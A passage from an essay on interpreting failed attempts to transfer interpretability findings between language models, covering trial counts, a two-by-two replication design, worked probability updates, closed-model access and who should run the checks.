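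The 3/n rule needs adjusting when successes also happen by chance. Jacopin's models sometimes ended a line with the target rhyme without any steering. With one Gemma transcoder, this happened in 21 of 720 lines, and the smallest detectable success rate under steering was 6.1%. With another transcoder and a different target rhyme, it never happened, and the smallest detectable rate was 1.3%. Both thresholds are far below the 70% success rate reported for Claude, so these tests could easily have detected an effect of the original size.

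An earlier version of Jacopin's experiment used only 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a rate near zero from any rate under 40%. After a reviewer asked for this calculation, Jacopin reran the experiment with many more lines, and only then noticed that the injected word was appearing at the start of the line instead of the end.

It is better to calculate how many trials are needed before running the transfer test. To have about a 95% chance of at least one success, a team needs 15 trials if the true success rate is 20%, and 300 if it is 1%. The team should also plan for an effect smaller than the published one.

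### Varying the method and the model separately

A transfer attempt usually changes both the model and the method, so either change could explain a failure. *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2023) proposes the Systematic Replications Framework, a way to plan tests that avoids this ambiguity.

Any test of "X affects Y" depends on two sets of auxiliary hypotheses. One set links X to what the researchers manipulate, and the other links Y to what they measure. The framework begins with a close replication that changes neither the manipulation nor the measurement. Researchers then keep the manipulation and try other measurements, and after that they return to the original measurement and try other manipulations. They choose each change to test a plausible objection. If the effect disappears when only the measurement has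 changed, researchers suspect the measurement first.

For the copying head, X is the loss of the head and Y is the loss of copying. The manipulation sets the head's output to zero, and the measurement is the drop in the probability of "green". A team could first change the measurement by keeping the zeros but counting how often the model's top guess changes. It could then change the manipulation by replacing the head's output with its average value and measuring the probability of "green" again. If the effect depends on using zeros, it may well be an artifact of the ablation.

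Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that a claim is degenerating, in Lakatos's sense, if it survives only by being tied to more and more specific procedures. However, changing one thing at a time misses cases where two changes matter only in combination, as with the two heads that can each make up for the loss of the other.

Applied to a transfer attempt, the same idea leads to a two-by-two design.

| | Original model | Target model |
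|---|---|---|
| Original method | The published finding | Often not run |
| New method | Often not run | The failed transfer |

Filling in the two missing cells gives four possible patterns.

| New method on the original model | Original method on the target model | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | No effect | The effect follows the model, so the models probably differ |
| No effect | Effect | The effect follows the method, so either the new method misses it or the original method produces it |
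| Effect | Effect | The new method fails only on the target model, because it does not suit that model or needs more search there |
| No effect | No effect | Only the original pairing works, which suggests an artifact or a finding that depends on very particular settings |

Resolving the second pattern requires two more checks. A positive control would show whether the new method can detect such effects, and a random baseline would show whether the original method can create them.

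A choice that both methods share can still mislead. Jacopin compared two kinds of transcoder, per-layer and cross-layer, on a Llama model and a Gemma model, by steering at the end of the prompt towards a chosen word. At first, the per-layer transcoder raised the word's probability by 0.99 in Llama, while the cross-layer one did almost nothing. This apparent difference between the tools came from an error in how the code ranked the cross-layer features. After the correction, the cross-layer transcoder raised the probability by about 0.9. Both transcoders still failed on Gemma, which suggested a difference between the models, but the automatic ranking that both methods used had chosen poor features for Gemma. Features that Jacopin picked by hand brought the word's probability to 0.46 in that model.

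Researchers also can't always use the original method on the target model, because a transcoder only fits the model it was trained on. The closest equivalent is to train a new transcoder by the same recipe, with the same number of features and similar data, and to check that it reconstructs activations about as well as the original did.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç think the framework would suit collaborations between opponents. The two sides can disagree about which method is better, as long as they agree before the experiment on what each pattern of results would mean.

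### The example after three checks

In the earlier numerical example, a failed transfer left the probabilities at 0.23 for an artifact, 0.38 for a model difference and 0.39 for a finding true of both models. Suppose the second team adds a positive control, repairs its method until the control passes, and extends its search to match the original. Together these steps lower the chance of missing a real effect from 0.40 to 0.10. The team runs the test again and still finds nothing.

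This improved test replaces the first one, since it would have detected anything the first could. The overall probability of failure is

$$0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.44$$

and dividing each part by the total gives 0.32, 0.54 and 0.14. The finding is now probably false of the target model, but the artifact explanation has become more likely too.

Next, someone repeats the original experiment on random networks, and the effect does not appear. Suppose a real finding had a 0.95 chance of passing this check and an artifact had a 0.30 chance, because some artifacts appear only in trained networks. Updating the three probabilities as before gives 0.13, 0.69 and 0.18.

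| | Artifact | Model difference | True of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer attempt | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| After the first failure | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| After the improved test also fails | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| After the original passes the random-network check | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| If the original had failed that check instead | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A model difference is now by far the most likely explanation. The probability that the finding was real in the original model is 0.87, up from 0.85 before the transfer attempt.

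The team needed both kinds of check. If it had gone straight to the random networks without improving its own test, the probability of an artifact would have dropped to 0.09, but a model difference and a finding true of both models would have been almost equally likely, at 0.45 and 0.46.

The result depends on the invented 0.30. If nearly every plausible artifact would pass the random-network check, passing it is only weak evidence against an artifact, and the team should pick a check better suited to the artifact it suspects.

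### When the original model is closed

Outsiders cannot run their code on a closed model's activations or repeat the original experiment with the company's transcoder on a scrambled copy of its network. In the example, they could not get past the third row of the table. However much they improved their test of the target model, the odds of an artifact versus a model difference would stay at three to five.

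Outsiders can get some indirect evidence about a closed model. If the original method also finds its effect in random versions of open models, the method is suspect in the closed model too. If it does not, as with Jacopin's random Gemma models, one general objection to the method is weaker, but the result from the closed model remains unchecked. Outsiders can also test predictions about a closed model's answers without access to its activations. Hanna and Ameisen's test of whether a model writes "a" or "an" before "accountant" is one example. A correct answer is consistent with the claim that the model plans ahead, but it cannot show that the plan is located at a particular token.

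The artifact explanation therefore remains unresolved until the developer acts. The company could run outsiders' code, let them run it on its servers, or publish the controls and the full record of its search. The test of asking Claude about a concept other than the injected one also depends on Anthropic.

Under the NeurIPS conference's checklist, which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reprints, access to closed models may be limited, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should have some path to reproducing or verifying the results. Ordinary customer access shows only the model's answers, so it doesn't provide such a path for a claim about the model's activations.

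### Cost and the burden of proof

The checks vary widely in how much time and money they take. Working out the smallest detectable effect takes a few minutes, and Jacopin ran every experiment, including the random networks, on one consumer graphics card. The LessWrong author had to rent eight data-centre GPUs to run Llama 405B, and could afford to test only two concepts, at reduced numerical precision. Training a series of models that differ in one respect can cost far more than the original study. Davis-Stober et al. (2025) point out in *How can we make sound replication decisions?* that scientists have to decide whether a finding is worth replicating, and how, because money and researchers' time are limited.

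The original team should arguably run most of the checks, because it made the claim, its code already works, and it knows how many settings it tried. It can run a random baseline with a fraction of the work outsiders would need to reconstruct the experiment. If others have to run the checks, a team also has little reason to look hard for problems in a striking result.

However, no team can test its finding in every model, and reporting a finding in one model doesn't imply that it holds in others. A misplaced input or a badly chosen layer is enough to cause a failure, and if the original team had to investigate every failure, careless critics could take up its time indefinitely. Uygun-Tunc therefore argues that the replicator also has a duty to work out which auxiliary assumption most urgently needs testing and to design the study around it.

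It is probably fairest for whoever makes a claim to run the checks for it. A team that reports a mechanism in one model should give readers a suitable baseline, its code and a record of its search. If it claims that "language models" have the mechanism, it should also have tested several models. A second team that reports only that it found nothing needs to provide just its settings and scores. But if it claims that the target model lacks the mechanism, it also needs a positive control and an estimate of the smallest effect it could have detected. Anyone who claims that the models differ should be able to name the difference and test it. The rule needs exceptions for closed models, because only the developer can run some of the checks, including those that its critics' claims depend on.

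Researchers also need some reward for doing this work. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a reproducibility challenge in 2026 that invited people to test published results in new settings and against stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones. Jacopin's study of rhyme planning began as a submission to that challenge.
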